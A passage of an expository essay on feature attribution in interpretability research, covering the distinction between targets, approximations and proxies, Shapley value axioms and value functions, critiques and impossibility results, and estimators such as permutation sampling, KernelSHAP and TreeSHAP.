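# When approximations of ideal interpretability measures disagree

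## Targets, approximations and proxies

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs. Much of it consists of measuring how much one part of a system matters: an input feature, a component inside the network, or an example in the training data. Researchers have defined exact measures of this, but most require too much computation for systems of realistic size. People use measures that are easier to compute instead, and these often give conflicting results. Consciousness science has the same difficulty. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to a quantity, Φ, that measures how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its parts, and nobody has computed Φ for a brain.

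Observing a system's behaviour does not settle such questions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that two networks can give identical outputs on every input but compute them differently. Settling these questions requires examining the system's internals, and there are several ways to do that.

An *attribution* is a set of numbers that divides credit for an output among candidates. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attributions by whether the credit goes to features of the input (such as the income and age on a loan application), training examples, or the model's internal components. The three research communities that study these developed mostly separately, but they rely on the same few techniques: changing something and observing the output,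 taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one.

An *intervention* means setting part of a system to a chosen value, running the rest of the computation, and recording what happens to the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, show how this differs from correlation with an example about refusals. A model's activations at one layer (the numbers its internal units produce on a given input) might predict whether it will refuse a request without causing the refusal, since something earlier in the network could cause both. Overwriting those activations and counting refusals directly tests whether they have a causal effect.

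The standard intervention in language models is *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations of one component. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones, and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Intervening on an input feature is simpler, because she only replaces the feature with its value in a *baseline*, a reference input with which the actual one is compared.

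### One function, four correct answers

When its inputs are 0 or 1, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a logical OR, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. How much does x₁ matter at the actual input (1, 1), given the baseline (0, 0)?

| Question about x₁ | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far does the output fall when x₁ alone goes back to the baseline? | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 | 0 |
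| How far does the output rise when x₁ alone leaves the baseline? | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 − 0 | 1 |
| What does x₁ add on average, over both orders of adding the two features? | (1 + 0) / 2 | 1/2 |
| How steeply does the output change as x₁ moves away from 1? | ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂, with x₂ = 1 | 0 |

The 1/2 is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is a feature's contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. The last row is the *gradient* at the input. All four numbers are correct, and f is fully known, so we could not choose between them by learning more about f.

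Removal scores, addition scores and Shapley values suit different purposes. The output rose from 0 to 1, but the removal scores of x₁ and x₂ sum to 0, their addition scores sum to 2, and their Shapley values sum to 1. Anyone who wants scores that add up to the change in output therefore has a reason to prefer Shapley values. An engineer who wants to know whether the output stays at 1 without x₁ needs its removal score of 0, and its Shapley value of 1/2 would mislead her.

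*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which presents a framework covering 26 explanation methods, gives general forms for these measures of a feature's importance. Here u(S) is the output when only the features in a set S are present, and D is the full set. The removal measure for feature i is u(D) − u(D∖{i}), and the addition measure is u({i}) − u(∅). Both use a single comparison per feature, while the Shapley value averages the change in output from adding the feature to every possible set of other features.

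The structure of the OR function also appears in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Patching corrupted activations into one component changes nothing because the other still works, but patching clean activations into either one during a corrupted run restores the answer. The "backup heads" that researchers have found in language models behave roughly like this, taking over when someone disables the attention head that normally does the job. The backup is incomplete, however. In one measurement it restored about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original head would show only about 30% of its true contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same disagreement between removing and restoring components for any number of redundant components,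 and notes that someone using only one of these interventions would report an anomaly, such as a component that seems dispensable.

If both components are necessary (a logical AND), the pattern reverses. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring either one alone does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that a greedy search using only restoration on such a gate discards the first component it tries and recovers at most half the gate.

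The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), f is already 1 at the baseline, and removal, addition and the Shapley value all assign 0 to both features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the baseline (0, 0) yields credits of (1/2, 1/2) and the baseline (1, 0) yields (0, 1).

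A *target* is the exactly defined quantity that a researcher wants, whether or not anyone can compute it. Statisticians call this an estimand. Each row of the table is a different target, and changing a row's baseline gives another target. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers use words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" for different estimands, which makes results hard to compare.

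### Why exact values are out of reach

Two features give four sets to evaluate, and d features give 2ᵈ. An exact Shapley value for a general model needs all of them, while removal needs only one extra evaluation per feature. Twenty features give about a million sets, each of which may require an average over many model runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For model components, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, but its full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. For training data, evaluating each subset requires retraining the model. Φ requires a search over ways of cutting a system into parts, and *PyPhi* (2017), which documents the standard software, counts 2ⁿ two-way cuts for n units. The current version of the theory allows cuts into any number of parts, and the number of these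 grows even faster. Some models have a structure that permits a shortcut (decision trees are the best-known case), but no general shortcut is known for computing these quantities in large neural networks.

### Approximations and proxies

A quantity that a researcher computes in place of a target can be either an approximation to it or a proxy for it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Integrated information theory*, where they object to their field's habit of describing measures taken from brain recordings as approximations to Φ. They argue that A approximates B only if both are well defined and it is possible to determine a bound on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravitation is an approximation to general relativity because physicists can calculate the most that a rocket's Newtonian path will differ from the more accurate relativistic one.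 Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two even in theory, but people use it because it is practical and informative. The brain measures are also proxies, because Φ is undefined for a system whose next state depends on more than its present one, as the brain's does.

Taken literally, requiring a worst-case bound would exclude most statistical estimation, including random sampling. But Barrett and colleagues also count estimates of transfer entropy as approximations. Transfer entropy measures how much one signal helps to predict another, and the estimates converge on its true value as the amount of data grows. So an *approximation* is a computable quantity whose distance from a well-defined target can be bounded or shown to shrink with more computation. A *proxy* is a computable quantity that stands in for a target without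 either guarantee.

Whether a number is an approximation or a proxy depends on which quantity it is used to estimate. For example, a good estimate of the transfer entropy between two EEG channels, which record electrical activity at the scalp, approximates that transfer entropy but is only a proxy for the flow of information between the regions of cortex underneath.

Unless one knows more about the function, no bound connects the gradient at a point to the effect of removing a feature. In the running example, the gradient and the removal effect of x₁ are both 0 at (1, 1), which might suggest using the gradient as a proxy for removal, since it takes little compute. Replacing the term x₁x₂ with x₁¹⁰x₂ leaves the outputs at all four corners unchanged, so removal, addition and Shapley value stay at 0, 1 and 1/2. But the gradient drops to −9, and higher exponents can make it as negative as one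 likes.

Knowing how sharply the function can curve would give a bound on the error, but the bound may be useless. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which flattens out as x grows. The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, while its gradient at 1 is 0.034. The standard curvature bound on the gradient estimate's error is 12.5, even though the function's output stays between 0 and 1. The gradient formally counts as an approximation here, but a bound this loose is no reason to trust it, so the size of a bound matters as much as its existence.

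Software labels can also blur the distinction between approximations and proxies. *PyPhi* lists two "approximations" to Φ. One checks only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, in one direction or the other, which for 20 units means 40 cuts instead of about a million. Because Φ depends on the least damaging cut, searching fewer cuts gives an upper bound, though of unknown tightness. The other ignores any new causal structure that a cut might create, and its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. By the criterion of Barrett and colleagues, this second shortcut is a proxy.

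### Three causes of disagreement

When two numbers for the same part of the same model differ, the methods may have different targets, one of them may have a systematic error, or the difference may be sampling noise. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, draw a similar distinction among Shapley methods alone. They sort 24 algorithms by how each removes a feature, which determines the target, and by how each makes the calculation tractable.

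Comparing definitions shows when measures have different targets. If one team reports 0 for x₁ and another reports 1/2, and both calculated correctly, more computation won't make the results agree. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement among popular methods to differences in how they measure effects, and less to the quality of the explanations. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share definitions of absence, baseline and other such terms, which seems too strong. A removal effect of 0 and an addition effect of 1 together identify x₁ as redundant, though neither number does so alone. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about a model from differences between targets, provided that they know which target each number measures.

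Systematic error is a gap between the computed value and its target that remains when someone repeats the calculation. Suppose the target is the average gradient of f with respect to x₁ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is 1/2. Averaging over K evenly spaced points, the last of them at the input itself, gives 0 for K = 1, 0.45 for K = 10 and 0.495 for K = 100, so the error is 1/(2K). The procedure involves no randomness, so a second run reproduces the error exactly, but increasing K reveals it. Other systematic errors do not shrink with more computation. A faulty Shapley estimator that always adds x₁ before x₂ returns 1 for x₁ however many samples it uses, and only comparison with an exact value can reveal the error. That comparison requires a system small enough, or simple enough in structure, to compute the exact value in practice.

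Sampling noise comes from estimators that draw at random. If an estimator picks the order of the two features by coin flip, each draw credits x₁ with either 0 or 1. The average of 100 draws typically misses 1/2 by about 0.05, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.005. Repeated runs show the size of the noise, and more draws reduce it. With ordinary numbers of draws, the noise can change which features rank highest. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley estimators, on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

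Measuring an explainer's noise first can change the conclusions drawn from an experiment. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, rounded the age column of a census data set into bins and tested whether a fixed model's attributions for age changed more than they do when the explainer is rerun. They did in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, a sampling estimator of Shapley values, but in only two for LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly perturbed inputs. Patel proves that binning here amounts to explaining the same model at a different input against a different background, so the KernelSHAP result reflects a change in the target rather than an estimation error.

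A method can give consistent results and still have a large error. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) runs each method twice and uses the difference between the runs to correct for sampling error when comparing the method with a benchmark. That difference doesn't measure any bias the two runs share. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with SHAP, which fills in absent features from a background data set. Compressing the background into a few cluster centres makes repeated runs much more alike, but the resulting values can differ greatly from those computed with the full training data. This is a systematic error if the user believes the results are Shapley values for the full training data. Hwang and colleagues instead treat the background as part of the definition, so changing it changes the target.

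Sarpong and Commey propose first confirming that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of absent features, and finally measuring each method's error against a reference computed with a larger budget. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after all these checks. The larger budget reveals noise and other errors that shrink with computation, but it would not reveal the error of the estimator that always adds x₁ first.

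## Shapley values: one formula, several exact answers

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to share out money. Some players can cooperate, every possible group of them would earn a known amount, and they want to divide what they earn when everyone takes part. For a machine-learning model the players are usually input features, and a group's earnings become u(S), the model's output when only the features in S count as present. If there are d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

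φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The square bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula computes the average over orders described earlier.

Shapley's reason for this particular average was a set of axioms:

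- Efficiency: the values add up to u(D) − u(∅), where D is the full set of features.
- Symmetry: two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Linearity: if u is a weighted sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values for the two.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. The proof starts with the function that equals 1 when every feature in a group T is present and 0 otherwise, for any group T. Features outside T add nothing, so they get 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of these functions plus a constant, so linearity determines the shares in every case. For example, the OR function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0), combines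 three of these functions with weights 1, 1 and −1, so x₁ gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Symmetry is a necessary part of this list, although the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP treats it as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. For the product x₁x₂x₃, a rule that always adds the features in the same order gives x₃ all the credit, yet it satisfies every condition that the SHAP paper retains.

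The theorem assumes a *value function* u, but a trained model doesn't define one. A credit model, for example, can't run on an application with the income missing, so somebody has to choose u by deciding what the output "without income" is. Sundararajan and Najmi review the choices in the literature and conclude that they make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That overstates it a little, because the theorem does fix the attribution once someone has chosen u, though it doesn't help them choose.

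### Three ways to make a feature absent

Write x for the input under explanation. Three value functions account for most of the literature.

The *fixed-baseline* value function replaces each absent feature with its value in one baseline x′, so u(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). It needs one model run per set and no estimation, but the resulting attributions depend on the baseline. Chen and colleagues' survey of Shapley algorithms describes two equivalent linear models, one coding male as 0 and the other as 1. For the same man and an all-zeros baseline, gender gets an attribution of 0 in one model and −10 in the other. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this dependence useful. If a rejected applicant can't change her age, using her own age in the baseline gives age an attribution of 0, so the explanation covers only things she can act on.

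The *interventional* value function (often called marginal) replaces the absent features with values from randomly chosen rows of the data and averages the outputs: u(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The resulting Shapley values are averages of fixed-baseline values over baselines drawn from the data. The name refers to an intervention on the model's inputs, not on the person they describe.

The *conditional* value function (also called observational) averages only over cases that match the present features: u(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If weight is present and body mass index is absent, it uses only body mass index values that are plausible for someone of that weight.

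The interventional and conditional versions are equal when the features are statistically independent, but they can differ when the features are dependent. In a simple example, the model is f = x₁, the input is (1, 1), and in the data x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁.

| Features present | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
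| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The interventional and conditional columns differ in a single entry. When only x₂ is present, the interventional entry is 1/2, the average over random draws of x₁. The conditional entry is 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. All three columns satisfy all four axioms. The model's output doesn't depend on x₂, but x₂ isn't a dummy in the conditional column, because it raises u by 1/2 when it is added first. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about u with axioms about the model, and most arguments over Shapley values involve some version of that confusion.

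Some methods draw each absent feature separately from its own distribution. Like the interventional rule, this breaks the link between present and absent features, but it also breaks the links among the absent features. For the model x₁x₂ on the same data, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the average output is 1/2 under the real distribution and 1/4 if the features vary independently. The attributions at (1, 1) therefore sum to 1/2 under the interventional rule and 3/4 under this variant.

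They also tried to restore uniqueness by stating the axioms for the model directly. With a few added axioms, such as one requiring that units of measurement not matter, fixed-baseline Shapley values are the only method that qualifies. But replacing one of the added axioms with another makes *integrated gradients* the only method. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

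### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since about 2019 over whether x₂ in the table should get 0 or 1/4.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that x₂ should get 0. A feature's contribution, in their view, is how the output changes when someone changes that input, and changing the value of x₂ fed to the model has no effect. The theory behind SHAP called for conditional expectations, but the software approximated them with interventional ones, which were easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional expectations were the right target all along, so the improvements made things worse.

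This argument matters in practice for discrimination audits. Suppose a lender bans a protected attribute from its model, and the model does ignore it. The attribute can still receive a large conditional value, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of the ten features in a diabetes data set, and the other seven still received non-zero conditional values.

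Conditional credit also depends on which features someone chooses to list. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be explained, without changing the model, the index received credit and the other features lost some. Similarly, in the toy example, adding eight more copies of x₁ to the data set would lower the conditional value of x₁ from 1/4 to 1/20, although the model is still f = x₁.

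The case for conditional values starts with the fact that the interventional rule runs the model on inputs that never occur, which in the example are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Such inputs are called *off-manifold* because they lie away from the region that real data occupy, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports several experimental failures that come from using them. Replacing f with h = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) leaves the output unchanged on every input that can occur, because x₁ − x₂ is 0 on all of them. The conditional values stay at 1/4 and 1/4, but the interventional values become 50.5 and −50. Training data cannot distinguish f from h, so these large values reflect model behavior that no training example constrained.

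A defender of interventional values can answer that supposedly impossible inputs do occur, through data-entry errors or a change in the population. If the input is (1, 0), f returns 1 and h returns 101, and someone debugging the model would want to know that in advance. The example also shows that the software's original shortcut, which used interventional values in place of conditional ones, was in general a proxy and not an approximation, because raising the 100 makes the gap between the two values arbitrarily large.

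Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result is less informative than it looks, because the test measures the same effect that the interventional values compute. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how far the log odds fall when feature i is set to its mean.

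The second task used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Interventional values did the same when the model was an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. For scientific discovery, then, changing the model may be a faster remedy than changing the value function.

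The Lasso chooses among correlated genes, which is a problem for any ranking meant to hold beyond one trained model. If f = x₁ and g = x₂ fit the data equally well, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f and x₂ first for g. A single ranking for both models must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general theorem that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear.

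Conditional values are also hard to estimate, even with plenty of computing time. The interventional average needs only random rows of data, and the estimate converges as the number of rows grows. The conditional average needs rows that match the input, and with continuous features there may be none except the input itself. In that case the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and the Shapley values are equal for every feature. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this effect on the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise. Researchers avoid this problem by accepting near matches or by training a second model to estimate the conditional averages. Chen and colleagues note that the error of these estimates is hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple synthetic cases. Many published conditional values are therefore proxies, by the definitions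 used here, for the exact conditional values.

I don't expect more experiments to end this dispute, because the two sides want answers to different questions. Interventional values suit someone who wants to know how the output responds when an entry changes, while conditional values suit someone who wants to know what an entry reveals about the output, such as a regulator looking for features that stand in for a banned one.

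### Irrelevant features with non-zero values

Choosing a value function doesn't settle whether the resulting number is useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the game-theoretic framework doesn't match what people want explanations for, and advises against using it except in narrow settings. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued the point most forcefully, using counterexamples.

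*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define relevance for models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features do, and from which no feature can be removed without breaking the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva searched through small functions and found irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values and relevant features with Shapley values of exactly 0.

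One of their functions is easier to follow as an alarm. Three sensors read 0 or 1, and a switch arms the system. The alarm sounds when it is armed and exactly one sensor reads 0. Currently, it is armed and all three sensors read 1, so it is silent. The sensor readings alone guarantee silence, so the switch is irrelevant, but changing any one sensor reading would set the alarm off. If all 16 input combinations are equally likely, each sensor has a Shapley value of about −0.12, while the irrelevant switch has the largest value, about 0.17.

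The opposite failure can occur with only three features. Let x₃ select whether x₁ or x₂ becomes the output, and let all three be 1. Holding x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, and neither is enough alone, so x₃ is relevant even though its Shapley value is 0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two authors, extends the constructions to functions with arbitrarily many features. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected the paper, which the authors disclose, and they refer readers to the public reviews. Their lower bound on how often an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value is weak, covering roughly 250 of the 65,536 functions of four features and, in general, about the square root of the number of possible functions. However, they describe the bound as loose, and their earlier search suggested that such cases are fairly common.

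In the alarm example, the features are independent, so interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal, and choosing one over the other doesn't avoid the problem. Using a fixed baseline of all zeros doesn't avoid it either, because the switch then gets 1/4 and still ranks first.

A better reply is that the switch's Shapley value correctly answers a different question. Averaged over sensor readings, an armed alarm sounds 3/8 of the time and a disarmed one never does, so arming it raises the expected output. The sensor readings then bring it down to 0. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper's claim that Shapley explanations assign a contribution of 0 to any feature with no influence on the prediction, and they treat the counterexamples as contradicting that claim. But the dummy axiom guarantees 0 only for a feature that adds nothing to any set, and the switch adds something to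 most sets. "Irrelevant" also has other meanings. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes this from having no statistical association and from being useless for prediction. If the outcome is whether the alarm sounds, the switch is causally relevant by that definition.

This reply defends the mathematics of Shapley values but not a common use of them. A rejected loan applicant who reads the top-ranked feature as the one to change could be making the same mistake as someone who flicks the alarm's switch. Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features from a list of all the abductive explanations instead, which gives irrelevant features 0 by construction. They concede that these scores would be difficult to compute for complex models, so anyone who adopts them as the target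 will need substitutes for them too.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines what anyone can infer about a model from its attributions. Later summaries of the theorem often omit its conditions.

The attribution method has to be *complete*, meaning that the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over a reference distribution. It also has to be *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Together these conditions imply that feature j's attribution in such a model is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ. The model class has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour close to the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. The reference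 distribution also has to put some weight on points that aren't close to the input.

Someone might use the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises when feature j rises slightly. For any rule that turns attributions into answers, the worst-case chance of being right when the truth is yes plus the worst-case chance of being right when the truth is no is at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

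A one-feature example shows why. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the input is x = 0. Three models equal x, −x and 0 respectively between −1/2 and 1/2, and the same formulas minus 2 elsewhere. Each model outputs 0 at the input and −1 on average, so each gives x an attribution of 0 − (−1) = 1. Yet their slopes at the input are 1, −1 and 0. Changing the models' outputs outside the middle interval could produce any other attribution without affecting these slopes, so the attribution carries no information about the slope at 0. The jumps at ±1/2 aren't essential, because a neural network can replace them with steep slopes.

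Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet the conditions. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in the required sense. In the earlier example, x₂ gets a conditional value of 1/4 even though the model f = x₁ has no term in x₂. Conditional values therefore need separate treatment, which Bilodeau and colleagues leave to future work.

The theorem guarantees failure only in the worst case over a rich class of models, and knowing more about the model can remove that guarantee. If the model above were known to be a straight line, an attribution at any input other than the mean would reveal the slope exactly. The theorem also does not establish how often attributions mislead people about the models they actually train.

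The theorem concerns what follows for a user when a method satisfies both completeness and linearity, as several do. It would hold even if every method agreed. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that give credit to groups of features, presents the theorem as one about highly non-linear models. This is slightly too narrow, since at x = 0 even the straight lines x and −x both get an attribution of 0.

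*Sum-of-Parts* also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer only negative results with no clear way forward, but they do suggest stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. For the three models above, comparing a model's outputs at 0 and 0.1 shows whether it rises, falls or is flat. This takes two runs and no attribution, though a question about many features at once can need far more runs.

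## How Shapley values are estimated, and how large the errors are

The value function u determines one correct Shapley value for each feature, and the remaining problem is to compute it. A model with 30 input features has 2³⁰ feature subsets, a little over a billion. If u averages over 100 background rows, computing the values exactly by enumeration takes about 100 billion model runs for a single input.

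No algorithm is likely to compute exact Shapley values efficiently for every model. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, cite a proof that computing them for general neural networks is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the settings of a logical formula's variables that make it true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP problem, such as deciding whether such a setting exists. But the proof concerns the worst case, so exact values could still be easy to compute for a particular network.

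The structure of some models makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. For a linear model, the interventional formula given earlier, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), takes one multiplication per feature. Additive models and decision trees also allow exact computation in polynomial time. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) does the same for models whose output is a sum of products with one factor per feature. These include Cox models (used to predict survival times), Poisson regression, naive Bayes classifiers and some support vector machines.

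The difficulty of computing Shapley values exactly depends on the output scale as well as the type of model. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the formula above applies. The odds are a product of one factor per feature, and exact computation is still tractable. On the probability scale, it is #P-hard in general, even if the features are independent. Each scale defines a different target, so someone who wants contributions to the probability but computes contributions to the log odds to save time has changed the target.

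### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with every feature absent and compute u(∅).
3. Make the features present one at a time, in that order, and credit each with the change in u.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

Each ordering of the features takes d + 1 evaluations of u and gives one sample of every feature's credit. The credits in an ordering sum to u(D) − u(∅), so sampling error affects only how this total is divided among the features.

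That uncertainty shrinks slowly. Suppose the difference between two features' credits has a standard deviation of 1 across orders, and their true Shapley values differ by 0.02. After n orders, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√n, so it takes 10,000 orders to reduce the standard error to 0.01, half the true gap. With only 1,000 orders, the estimates would rank the two features the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. A true gap of 0.002 would need a million orders for the same relative precision. For the model with 30 features and 100 background rows, 10,000 orders take about 29 million model runs, far fewer than 100 billion but still a lot for one explanation.

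Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate and takes little computation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact answer if features interact at most in pairs. This works because the credit for a pairwise interaction goes to whichever feature arrives later, and each feature arrives later in exactly one of the two orders. For the OR function from earlier, one such pair of orders gives x₁ its correct value of 1/2.

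Averaging an order with its reverse no longer guarantees exact Shapley values when three features interact. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to x₃, and its reverse gives it all to x₁. Their average is (1/2, 0, 1/2), but the Shapley values are 1/3 each, so more orders are needed.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator that works for any model, relies on a different route to the same numbers. It fits a linear function to u, with one coefficient per feature, by choosing φ₁, …, φ_d to minimise

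Σ k(S) · [u(S) − φ₀ − Σⱼ∈S φⱼ]², with k(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

The outer sum runs over all sets except the empty and the full one, and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The fit must match u exactly on the empty and full sets, so φ₀ = u(∅) and the other coefficients sum to u(D) − u(∅). With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the OR function, both single-feature sets have u = 1, and φ₁ and φ₂ must sum to 1. Minimising (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)² under that constraint gives φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/2.

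Fitting the regression to all the sets would take as much computation as enumeration, so in practice the software samples sets with probability proportional to k(S) and fits the regression to the sample. The weights favour very small and very large sets. With 30 features, about a quarter of the draws have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, although only 60 of the billion sets fit that description.

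KernelSHAP's regression recovers the exact Shapley values for any u when it includes every set, however non-linear the model is. Users often call the method a local linear approximation, which wrongly suggests that it must fail for strongly non-linear models. The error comes from sampling, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, as in permutation sampling. They also derive a formula for the size of the error, which a user can estimate from the same draws. They checked the formula on a function of four features by repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, and it matched the observed spread even at 256 draws. This was an easy test, because four features give only 14 sets to sample from.

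They nonetheless suggest preferring permutation sampling, because its paired version has an "additive recovery" property that paired KernelSHAP lacks. For example, a feature that takes part in no interaction adds the same amount in every order, so permutation sampling gets its value right from the first order sampled. In a sampled regression like KernelSHAP's, noise from the other features can affect that feature's coefficient.

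### TreeSHAP and a hidden change of target

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the prediction. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid enumerating subsets. It comes in two forms with different value functions.

The *interventional* form compares the explained input with one background row at a time. For each leaf, the algorithm checks each feature tested on the path to it. If only the explained input passes a feature's tests, that feature must be present for the tree to reach the leaf. If only the background row passes, the feature must be absent. If both pass, the feature makes no difference, and if neither does, the leaf is unreachable. Suppose *a* features must be present and *b* must be absent. Each of the *a* features then gets the leaf's value times (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!, which is the share of orders in which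 it arrives last among the *a* features and before all of the *b* features. Each of the *b* features gets minus the leaf's value times *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!. Adding each feature's contributions across leaves and averaging over background rows gives the exact interventional Shapley values for that background.

The *path-dependent* form needs no background rows. When the tree tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training cases that went each way. This is fast and involves no randomness, but it can change which quantity is being estimated.

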